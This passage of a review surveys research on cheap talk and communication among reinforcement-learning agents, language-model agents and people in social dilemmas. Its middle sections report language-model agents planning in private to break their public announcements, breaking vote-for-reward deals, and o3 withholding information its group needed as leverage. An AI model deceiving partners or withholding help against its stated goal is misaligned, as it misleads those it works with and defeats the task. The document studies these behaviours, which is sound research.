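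Without information, the receiver's guess is 90° from each target on average. If the receiver learns exactly where its target is, its loss falls to zero and the sender's loss equals the angle between the two targets. Full disclosure therefore helps both agents when that angle is 60°, but at 120° it leaves the sender worse off than saying nothing would. Agents with standard learning methods behaved much as this predicts. They communicated less as the angle grew, and hardly at all at 120° or more.

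Noukhovitch and colleagues concluded that communication emerges only if both agents benefit from it, and that Cao and colleagues' negotiation game did not meet this condition. Selfish agents did learn to communicate in a modified version of the game. Their failure to do so in the original game is therefore better evidence about that game than about selfish agents in general.

*On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) found that adding a rival team can make agents learn a code faster, but the agents that talked to each other were teammates, so their interests did not conflict. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, reports that meaningful communication is not expected under full competition, which agrees with the results on the circle.

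### Rewarding agents for being heard

A message channel by itself also has little effect in Clean Up and Harvest. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had each of five selfish agents send a symbol at every step, and found almost no relation between what one agent sent and what another did next.

Their remedy was to pay agents for sending messages that change what others do. Let p(a | m) be the listener's probability of taking action a after message m, and p(a) the average of that probability over all the messages the sender might have sent. The sender's extra reward for influencing that listener is

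Σ p(a | m) · log [p(a | m) / p(a)],

where the sum runs over the listener's actions. Suppose the sender is equally likely to send either of two symbols, and the listener cleans the river with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so either symbol earns 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37. If the listener ignores the symbols, the reward is zero.

Only the choice of symbols earned this reward. The agents' moves still depended on apples alone, so Jaques and colleagues argue that a listener will respond only to messages that help it. Final group rewards were:

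| Agents | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selfish agents | 89 | 485 |
| Influence through symbols | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through moves, using the other agents' actual policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through moves, using a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Influence through symbols nearly doubled the group's reward in both games. Agents without symbols, which earned the influence reward through their moves, did slightly better still in both games when that reward was calculated from the others' actual policies. When it was calculated from a learned model of the others, they did far better in Clean Up but much worse in Harvest. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the influence reward itself rather than the symbols. Moves can also carry information. One agent in Clean Up learned to stand still unless it was going for an apple, so another agent could infer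 from its movement that there was an apple out of view.

Jaques and colleagues also found that agents that responded more to messages earned higher individual rewards. The correlation was 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Harvest, across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds. This is weak evidence that responding to messages raised rewards, because a run in which training went well might produce both responsive agents and high rewards. A message that helps the listener can also hurt the group. In Harvest, for example, it could lead the listener to the last apples in a patch. As the researchers acknowledge, their agents met repeatedly, so a sender that misled others would lose its influence. That risk would deter a sender less if it met each listener only once.

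The influence reward also depends on the agents having a working channel from the start. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the sender had to reach a phone booth in a maze before it could send anything. The influence reward was not enough to get the sender to the booth.

### Messages that nobody uses

An agent's messages can predict its actions and still have no effect on other agents. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. They trained pairs of agents on one-round games with new random payoffs each time. Both agents saw all the payoffs and exchanged symbols before acting.

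A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the amount of information that an agent's symbol carries about its own next action. It is zero if the two are unrelated. Lowe and colleagues measured it under four conditions:

| Condition | Two actions per agent | Eight actions per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Listener receives a random symbol instead | 0.20 | 0.60 |
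| No training of the symbol output | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for symbols and actions | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The agents seemed to announce their next actions even when no other agent could receive the messages. This happened because each agent chose its actions and symbols with the same network. To choose an action, the network has to sort situations by what the agent is about to do. The symbol output reads from the same internal layer, so the symbols vary with the action even when the connections to that output are random and untrained. The effect almost disappears when separate networks produce the actions and the symbols.

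The symbols were of little use to the listeners, because a classifier could predict a co-player's action about as well from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and the symbol.

Lowe and colleagues tested listening directly by changing only the message and recording how the listener's action probabilities shifted. The message made practically no difference in 89% of games with two actions per agent, and in 99.9% of games with eight. Jaques and colleagues' influence reward uses the same kind of comparison, so this criticism applies to their speaker-consistency scores but not to the influence reward.

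Simpler tests of listening can mislead. Suppose a sender always announces its action truthfully and the listener always picks the best reply. With random payoffs, each reply is best about half the time, so over many games the listener's actions look unrelated to the announcements. Switching off the channel after training can also mislead, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages carried no information. A higher reward with a channel than without one is better evidence, but Lazaridou and Baroni caution that the extra network capacity may have helped the agents learn.

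None of these measures shows who benefits from the communication. A listener can react strongly to a message that leaves it worse off, so Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguish communication from manipulation.

In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues encouraged senders to signal and listeners to respond during training. This made a code easier to learn and improved the agents' performance. The method helps agents start communicating, but a selfish listener still has no lasting reason to trust a sender that gains by misleading it.

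### Contracts that the environment enforces

Cao and colleagues' selfish agents did well with proposals that became binding once accepted. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) extends this idea to whole Markov games. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. The contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it. The agents can still choose any action, and the payments always add up to zero.

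Their contract for the prisoner's dilemma makes a defector pay the other player. With the payoffs from the first section and a payment of 2.5, the game becomes:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Defect | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

If both defect, the payments cancel out. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, by 0.5 against a cooperator and by 1.5 against a defector. Without the contract both players would defect and get 1, so both accept it. Voluntary gifts do not have this effect, because a selfish player has no reason to give anything after the moves are made.

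Christoffersen and colleagues prove that self-interested agents will reach the highest possible total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if they can observe everything and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy from any point in the game onwards. One agent proposes a contract, and the others will accept it if it leaves them at least as well off as rejecting it. The proposer keeps the rest of the reward, so it does best by making the total as large as possible.

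This also means that the proposer gets the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can add a signing fee of 2, leaving it with 5 and the other player with 1, no more than that player would get from mutual defection. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unfair. A designer could cap the payments, but that might lower the total reward. The theorem no longer holds if several agents can make proposals, and it assumes that the agents' rewards are on a common scale.

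The researchers wrote the contract terms by hand, and the agents chose one number. In Clean Up, this number was the payment for each piece of waste removed. In Harvest, it was the charge for picking an apple with few others nearby. In the prisoner's dilemma, groups of two, four and eight agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward. Selfish agents without contracts settled on a poor outcome, whether or not they could give gifts.

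Ordinary training worked less well in Clean Up with four or eight agents, perhaps because the proposer had to judge contracts before the others had learned to respond to them. The researchers therefore trained the agents under random contracts first, then had them learn which to propose and accept. In Clean Up, Harvest and a traffic game, this two-stage training nearly always matched or beat a single controller that chose every agent's actions. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where selfish agents without contracts did best because the map was large enough for them to avoid each other.

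In the traffic game, an ambulance behind a line of slow cars loses 100 in reward for every step of delay, while each car loses only 1. Letting the ambulance pass lowers the cars' own reward, so they would never agree to it without something in return. A contract lets the ambulance transfer some of its reward to the cars in exchange for letting it pass.

The main objection is that the environment makes the payments automatically, so no agent can break a contract. Outside a simulation, somebody has to find out who defected and collect the money. If they succeed with probability p, the payment of 2.5 deters defection against a cooperator only when 2.5p is above 2, so p must be above 0.8. Larger payments could make up for worse enforcement if the defector can pay. These results show that selfish learners can find and accept good contracts, but not where the enforcement would come from.

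### A listener that keeps up

Recent work on cheap talk without enforcement is more encouraging than the early negotiation experiments. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) revisits Crawford and Sobel's game, in which a biased sender reports a number θ to a receiver. In the simulations, θ took 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The sender was a simple reinforcement learner that estimated the reward from each message for each value of θ. The receiver did not have to learn, because it always knew the sender's current policy and chose the best action given that policy.

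When the sender and receiver had the same interests, communication achieved at least 98% of its possible benefit in all 1,000 runs that started from babbling. If the sender happens to use a message slightly more often when θ is 0.2, the receiver immediately moves its action a little towards 0.2. This rewards the sender for using the message there, so it does so more often. A receiver that adjusts immediately to the sender therefore removes half of the difficulty that two learners face at the start.

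With the standard settings, the sender did not end up fully honest, even if it started that way. It sometimes tried messages at random, so the receiver treated every message with some caution and chose actions closer to the middle. The sender then gained by exaggerating to compensate.

With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, learning never settled. Calvano and colleagues prove that none of the game's equilibria is stable for this learner. In the simulations, the sender used the same message for all high values of θ, while its messages for lower values identified θ almost exactly but kept changing. At each lower value, the sender learned to send the message it had been using for a higher one, the receiver adjusted, and the sender switched again. On average, both players did better than in the best equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel's limit did not apply because it holds only for equilibria, which the players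 never reached.

The receiver's advantage probably explains much of this. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023), both the sender and the receiver were reinforcement learners, and they did settle into equilibrium play. Their messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the classical theory predicts. Calvano and colleagues show that their results also hold when the receiver learns faster than the sender, and suspect that a slower receiver would fare worse.

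The best training schedule also depends on how far the sender's and receiver's interests conflict. Reducing the sender's experimentation very slowly nearly always made it fully honest when their interests matched, but lowered its own payoff when it was biased.

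## Experiments with language-model agents that talk before acting

Agents that start with meaningless symbols need a lot of training before their messages mean anything. A language model has already learned from human text how to use words and how people tend to behave when they split a bill, share a lake or promise to help. Researchers can therefore skip this training and describe a game in a prompt, the text that a model receives as input. The model replies with a message or a move.

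The incentives also work differently. Rewards change a reinforcement learner's policy, whereas in the experiments below the model's parameters stay fixed and its payoff is a number in the prompt, usually next to an instruction to maximize it.

### What a payoff in a prompt can show

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that such a number "is not a stake" unless it carries over and limits what the agent can do later. A model trained to predict text has processed many accounts of people with something to lose, without ever having been in that position itself. It may cooperate because stories like the one in the prompt usually continue that way.

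A pilot study used 540 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four drew materials from a shared store over eight periods. Some agents had a reserve that started at 50 and lost 20 each period, and an agent whose reserve ran out left for good. To survive all eight periods, an agent needed about (8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75 units per period. Thirteen of the 60 Claude agents with a reserve requested only 13.4 on average and ran out. The program would have granted them up to 36 without taking anything from the others.

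Downes and colleagues concede that the pilot cannot test cooperation, because no agent's request reduced what the others got. Agents had nothing to gain by free-riding, so it is unsurprising that none did. The bankruptcies are more informative. The Claude agents acted as if the shortage in the story were real and missed the reserve, the only constraint that applied to them. The Llama and Nova agents did respond to the reserve. When the researchers asked how much they would take if others took little, Llama agents with a reserve named 12.1 units less than those without one, and Nova agents 8.8 less. Both moved towards the amount they needed to survive.

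A prompt experiment can show how a model acts when the prompt describes its goal and incentives, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model would pursue without that instruction. A model that breaks a promise after reading "maximize your final payout" may just be following the instruction. This result is still useful, because a company that sends an agent to negotiate will probably state its goal in a prompt too.

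### Promises that the experimenters assigned

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six one-shot games with three to five players. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two sizes of Qwen3. Each model read in its prompt what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then chose its actual move.

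| Game | What each player chooses | Measure of the group's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or expensive dish, with the bill split equally | A smaller bill |
| Public Goods | How many of 5 tokens to put in a pool that grows by half and is split equally | More tokens in the pool |
| Tragedy of the Commons | How many fish to catch, from 0 to 5; above an average of 3, everyone gets nothing | Whether the lake survives |
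| Volunteer's Dilemma | Whether to volunteer at a small cost; if nobody does, everyone loses 5 | Whether anyone volunteers |
| El Farol Bar | Whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half go | Whether the bar is overcrowded |
| Weakest Link | A costly effort from 0 to 5, with a reward that depends on the lowest effort | The lowest effort |

In 56.6% of scenarios, the models did not take the action they had announced. The researchers sorted these departures by their effect on the agent and on the group, assuming everyone else acted as announced. The last column shows how often models departed in each way when they could.

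| Kind of departure | Agent's payoff | Group's welfare | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Rises or stays the same | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Falls or stays the same | Rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Falls or stays the same | Falls or stays the same | 19.3% |

Many broken promises were therefore harmless by this measure. In Weakest Link, a player who has announced an effort of 5 can cut it to 2 if someone else has announced 2. This raises the player's payoff by 6 and lowers nobody else's.

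Whether a departure from an announced action counts as selfish or win-win depends on the welfare measure, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose one of three players in Public Goods has announced a contribution of 5 tokens and the others have announced 0. If everyone keeps their word, the contributor ends up with 2.5 and the others with 7.5 each. If the contributor keeps the tokens, all three have 5. This departure counts as selfish because the pool shrinks, and it would also count as selfish if welfare were measured by the sum of payoffs, which falls from 17.5 to 15. But the lowest payoff doubles, so an egalitarian would call the same departure win-win. In the fishing game, the measure doesn't take distribution into account. If four players announce 2 fish each and one takes 5, the lake survives and the departure counts as win-win.

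A bigger problem is that the models didn't choose these promises. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations, and each possible announcement came up equally often. An agent that ignored its announcement would therefore depart from it half the time in the three games with two actions and five times in six in the three games with six actions, an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini departed at exactly this rate at every group size, and the overall rate of 56.6% is only ten points lower. Many of the departures may come from models that ignored the announcement and looked for the best move.

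The models' explanations are consistent with this interpretation. GPT-5.1 rated 20,428 of them for awareness of breaking a promise, and most explanations from most models scored low. A low score does not rule out awareness, though, because a model's explanation may leave it out.

An agent that keeps its announcement is not always acting in good faith either. The smaller Qwen3 model had the lowest overall rate of departures from its announcements, 29.4%, and in Public Goods it always contributed what it had announced. But in Weakest Link it kept to its announced effort at least 94% of the time, including most of the cases where a lower effort would have helped it and hurt nobody, so it may just have been repeating the number in the prompt.

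### Promises that the models wrote

A sequel, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent privately planned its move and its message, announced a move in public, and chose its real move after seeing everyone's announcements. Afterwards it rated how much it trusted each of the others.

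| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

These figures are for groups in which all five agents used the same model. No model was consistently honest or dishonest, so a single rate per model would mean little.

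The rate at which agents break their announcements is a poor measure of cooperation, as the Diner's Dilemma shows. With five diners, everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. Switching to the expensive dish always raises a diner's own payoff by 3.8 and lowers each of the other four diners' payoffs by 1.2, so ordering it is usually defined as defection and ordering the cheap dish as cooperation. GPT-5.2 agents nearly always announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and they earned 2.00. Llama agents broke their announcements even more often, in 98.4% of cases, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which earned them 2.99.

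When agents broke an announcement, they had often described the deviation beforehand in their private plan. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% were planned this way. For GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% were, so most agents that deviated there seem to have changed their minds after hearing the others. The high figures need some caution because the prompt for the final move repeats the agent's private plan, and a model that follows the plan may be staying consistent with its own text.

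Repetition made some agents more honest. In Public Goods, GPT and Claude broke almost every announcement in the first round but at most about one in ten towards the end. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT broke more than 90% of its announcements throughout. Agents could also become honest without cooperating. When one Claude agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT agents, both models first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, while their payoffs stayed at 2.00, the result of mutual defection.

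Llama did badly when grouped with other models. A single Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62 each. If the other four agents always ordered the expensive dish, these payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. Llama's losses were larger when it announced last, after seeing all the other messages. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treated announcements as commitments while the others treated them as cheap talk. The payoff gaps lasted all ten rounds but were much smaller in the other games. Like the learning agents in cross-play, models that do well with copies of themselves can do badly with partners that have learned different habits.

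### Messages that make play steadier

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari tested whether messages make an agent's behaviour more consistent from round to round in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026). They ran 19,200 pairings of four small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters each). Each pair played ten rounds of one of four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Snowdrift (another name for Chicken) or Harmony, in which cooperating is best for everyone. In half the pairings, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every move.

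Agents switched actions between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. A low switching rate does not by itself show cooperation, because agents that always defect switch as little as agents that always cooperate. Telling whether the agents cooperated requires looking at their payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt here have the same payoffs as the tables in the first section.

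| Model | Switching, all games | Prisoner's dilemma payoff | Stag hunt payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% → 11% | 1.98 → 2.87 | 2.61 → 4.57 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% → 18% | 2.17 → 2.63 | 2.40 → 4.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% → 17% | 2.58 → 2.72 | 4.40 → 4.55 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% → 29% | 2.61 → 2.74 | 4.12 → 4.14 |

Averaged over the models, messages raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 59% to 82% of moves and the payoff from 2.34 to 2.74 per round. Payoffs also rose in the other games, from 3.38 to 4.37 in the stag hunt, 2.25 to 2.81 in Snowdrift and 3.40 to 4.43 in Harmony. The agents' play therefore became steadier mostly because they cooperated more consistently.

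Most of the improvement comes from two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched actions after every round. They did this even in Harmony, where switching away from cooperation can only lose money. Two agents that switch in step in the prisoner's dilemma average (3 + 1)/2 = 2, about what Qwen earned. Lorè and colleagues suggest that these models may avoid repeating their last answer, though they did not test this. If so, the messages helped mainly by correcting this habit. For Gemma and Falcon, switching fell by an average of about 11 points, and payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma rose by less than 0.15. Messages made play less steady in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, all of which used stories about friends or teams.

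The researchers also replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. Unrelated text about the colour of the sky and the sides of a square lowered it by 7.4 points. When the same unrelated text appeared as a message from the partner, switching rose by 8.2 points. Qwen's behaviour depended on both what the text said and where it appeared to come from. For Falcon, irrelevant text lowered switching as much as a real message did.

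### Public talk, private deals and shared resources

Communication can help more in larger groups, because one free rider can spoil cooperation for everyone. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play a public-good game for 20 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and whatever the agents contributed to a shared pool grew by 60% before they split it. Public messages raised the average cooperation rate of six models from 59% to 92%. Private messages alone raised it only to 70%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less with them than with no messages.

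The cooperation rate counts any contribution above zero as cooperation, so it misses some changes and exaggerates others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed 10 tokens per round without messages and scored 100%. Public messages led it to contribute all 20, which raised each agent's payoff from 26 to 32, but its score stayed at 100%. The baseline is also unreliable, since Gemini cooperated 96% of the time without messages in one experiment and 55.5% in another with the same set-up. With five trials per condition, small differences between models mean little.

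Talk was least effective with Qwen Plus, which still cooperated only 62% of the time with either kind of message and often contributed less than it had promised. Enforcement was more effective than talk for some models. Grok 3, for example, cooperated in 16% of cases without intervention and in all cases under a manager that could fine agents.

When groups elected their manager, candidates could privately offer rewards for votes. Both sides kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%. Nothing in the game enforced these deals, whereas the contracts that learning agents accept in simulations are binding.

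Experiments with language models on a shared resource go back at least to 2024, when Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which agents repeatedly decide how much to take from a stock that regrows. Seyedin and colleagues summarise its main finding as evidence that communication is critical for sustaining the resource. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) mention in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* that GovSim agents also preserved the resource better when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. A sentence in a prompt can therefore have an effect that designers of learning agents seek by changing the reward.

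The Concordia contest tested how well language-model agents cope with different social situations. Entrants built agents for several mixed-motive scenarios, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. According to Downes and colleagues, few of the agents did well across scenarios with different structures. They take this as a sign that the agents followed strategies described to them and had not learned to protect their own interests. It could equally reflect the ordinary difficulty of adapting to unfamiliar games and partners, which learning agents also face.

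### Failures without a temptation

Yadav and colleagues removed the conflict of interest almost entirely. Ten agents, all based on the same model, worked on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. They prompted every agent to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by asking for everything it needed and answering every request.

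To find out why models fell short, the researchers automated the requests first and then the replies. The table shows completed tasks as a share of the program's total.

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
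| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could clearly do the work, since it reached 95% once it no longer had to answer requests. About 39% of its private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent raised o3's output from 34 tasks to about 100.

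The evidence that o3-mini refuses to share is weaker. In normal play it truthfully answered 95% of the requests it received, yet its output fell by two thirds when the system sent requests automatically. An agent that refuses to share should not do worse because others ask more often. It may have failed to keep up with the extra requests, which would be a problem of competence.

Slow reactions can also damage cooperation. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had pairs of GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 agents play a continuous prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. The delay was the time before an agent's new move took effect and became visible to the other. Despite the title, the agents sent no messages. Exploiting a cooperator yields 5 per second instead of 3, so a five-second delay lets a defector gain about 10 extra before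 retaliation takes effect.

Mutual cooperation fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. The researchers argue that agents which mostly copy each other's moves get into long chains of retaliation at moderate delays, but have time for fewer rounds of retaliation at long delays. A simple program that usually copied and sometimes defected produced the same pattern. The recovery may partly reflect the short game, because the researchers measured only the last 20 seconds, which leaves time for at most one reaction when the delay is 20 seconds. They also ran only ten trials per condition and gave every agent the same highly agreeable personality.

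### Why the results differ

The choice of model cannot explain all the differences, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently in the two public-good experiments under nearly the same incentives. A token put in the pool returned 0.30 to its owner in the five-player version of *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* and 0.32 in the game of Seyedin and colleagues. Claude contributed less than its assigned announcement in 48% of cases in the first experiment, and gave everything after public talk in the second.

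Claude wrote its own messages in the second game, which might matter but probably isn't the full explanation. In the first round of *When Agents Lie*, Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote its own announcements, and it broke nearly all of them in Public Goods before it had seen any outcome. Repetition is a better candidate because it gives agents a reason to care about their reputation, and the rate of broken announcements fell after the first round. Repetition did not help with GPT's dinner orders, though.

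The wording and order of the prompts could also matter. *When Agents Lie* first asks each agent privately, in separate questions, what it plans to do and what it will announce, which may suggest to the agent that the two can differ. Seyedin and colleagues ask for the message and the contribution in a single reply. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

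Model size has no simple effect on how agents behave. Small models can look trustworthy because they fail to notice profitable deviations, or erratic because they avoid repeating themselves. Evidence on stronger reasoning is mixed. Downes and colleagues cite one study in which reasoning models became free riders in public-good games, and another in which they responded better to incentives that rewarded cooperation. Downes and colleagues predict that better reasoning will make models more likely to do whatever the stated payoffs reward.

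The newest models tested in these experiments are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their makers have since released stronger ones. If the prediction is right, those models should break more promises in one-shot games where doing so benefits them, and keep more when a partner can retaliate.

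## Experiments with people, and with people playing machines

Talk makes a large difference when people play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, although in theory it should make none. Psychologists have known this since the late 1950s and still disagree about the reason. The reason matters for games with machines, because a machine can propose a clear plan even if it has nothing like a conscience.

### Ten minutes of discussion

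Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977), in *Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior in a commons dilemma*, put people in groups of eight that played a single round for real money. Each person received $2.50 if everyone cooperated and nothing if everyone defected. Defecting always added $8 to a person's own earnings and took $1.50 from each of the other seven. Some groups could talk for about ten minutes before choosing. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, gives the results:

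| What the group did first | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| No talk | 30% |
| Talk about an unrelated topic (local incomes) | 32% |
| Discussion of the dilemma | 72% |
| Discussion, then a public promise from each person | 71% |

Participants took the game seriously. Some wept, and some asked to leave by the back door to avoid the people who had double-crossed them. The researchers became unwilling to run the experiment with people who already knew each other, because it might damage their relationships.

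### The average effect and what changes it

Pavitt (2018), in *The Path to Cooperative Action during Group Social Dilemmas*, cites meta-analyses by David Sally (1995) and Daniel Balliet (2010) to conclude that no known factor raises cooperation more than communication. A meta-analysis pools many experiments, usually by converting each result to an effect size. One common measure, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a d of 1 means that the average person who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not.

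Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found that communication increased cooperation, with an average effect size (d) of 1.01 over 45 comparisons. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups. In repeated games, whether people talked only beforehand or also during play made no clear difference.

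Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024) found a smaller effect in *Institutions and Cooperation*, which drew on six decades of experiments. The table shows results from their comparisons within studies. The last column is the range in which the effect in a new study should fall 95% of the time.

| Change to the game | Average d | Range for a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Players can punish | 0.60 | −0.64 to 1.84 |
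| Players can communicate | 0.46 | −0.69 to 1.62 |
| Players can reward | 0.46 | −0.88 to 1.79 |
| Stronger conflict of interest | −0.49 | −1.37 to 0.39 |
| Larger group | −0.35 | −1.36 to 0.66 |

The estimate for communication is based on 191 comparisons from 76 studies, with little sign that journals had favoured positive results. But the effects vary widely. If they follow a bell curve, communication would fail to help, or would do harm, in about one new study in five. The average matches Balliet's figure for written messages, so a shift from face-to-face talk to computer chat might explain why the newer estimate is lower, but this is only a guess because the analysis does not separate the two.

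In experiments, communication helped more when interests conflicted more, although theory suggests the opposite. *Institutions and Cooperation* measures common interest by K = (R − P)/(T − S), which compares the gain from mutual cooperation with the gap between the best and worst payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma from the first section has a K of (3 − 1)/(5 − 0) = 0.4. For each increase of 0.1 in K, which means less conflict, the effect of communication was about 0.1 smaller. This may be because people already cooperate when their interests are close, which leaves communication less to improve. A separate comparison between studies showed the same pattern, but the pattern was no longer clear after the researchers excluded experiments with imaginary or programmed partners.

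Whether messages go one way or both ways also seems to matter. In a game with a K of 0.4, the regression predicts almost the same rate of cooperation with one-way messages as with no communication. If half the players would cooperate without communication, two-way messages would raise that share to about 68%. Few of the experiments used one-way messages, so the estimate for them is imprecise.

### Promises, identity and expectations

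Dawes and colleagues found that ten minutes of talk about incomes raised cooperation by only two points, so getting to know the other participants cannot by itself explain their results. A sense of being a group could still grow out of working on a shared problem. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, compares group identity and social norms as explanations and argues that talk works mainly by activating norms. In two later experiments that Dawes describes, participants could not talk, but cooperation rose to about the level of the discussion groups when the experimenter read out a 938-word sermon about exploitation, whales and the good of the group. This supports the idea that norms matter, although Dawes acknowledges that the sermon mixed moral argument with logic, emotion and pressure to please the experimenter.

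The evidence on promises is mixed. Everyone in the last of the four conditions promised to cooperate, and 29% then defected. Requiring a promise raised cooperation no more than discussion alone, perhaps because a compulsory promise binds people less than a voluntary one and doesn't help others predict who will keep it. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland argued in 1994 that discussion works because it leads people to make commitments, which they then keep. But in a later experiment with strangers, structured promises did not raise cooperation.

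Kitakaji, Hizen and Ohnuma (2025) let only some members of a group communicate, to separate the effect of talking from the effect of being in a group where others talked. People who generally care about others' payoffs cooperated more whether or not they had taken part in the communication. Some of them had made no promise, so they could not all have been keeping one. People who care mainly about their own payoffs cooperated when they had taken part. A commitment may therefore matter most for the people who would otherwise be most likely to defect.

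Expectations are the third candidate. In all three studies that Dawes reviewed on this point, people who expected others to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves. Greed would produce the opposite, because a greedy player gains the most in total by free-riding on a cooperative group. The correlation does not prove that expectations cause cooperation, as people may assume that others are like them. Participants were very poor at predicting which individuals would defect, so discussion did not work by exposing them.

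These explanations can fit together. Someone who dislikes exploiting cooperators is in a stag hunt even if the cash payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, just like the learning agents penalized for earning more than others. For such a person, norms and promises make defecting less attractive, and discussion gives them confidence that others will cooperate. In an actual stag hunt with students, *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (2025) found that pairs chose stag more often over time only if they could communicate.

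What people say also makes a difference. Pavitt studied small groups that harvested from a shared pool which slowly regrew. Almost all the groups agreed on a roughly equal plan and kept to it, though they seldom stated their agreement explicitly. Groups with a specific plan, such as taking five points each per round, preserved the pool better than groups that only agreed to take "a small amount". More capable groups may have made more specific plans, so the plans may not fully explain the difference.

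### Shared resources outside the laboratory

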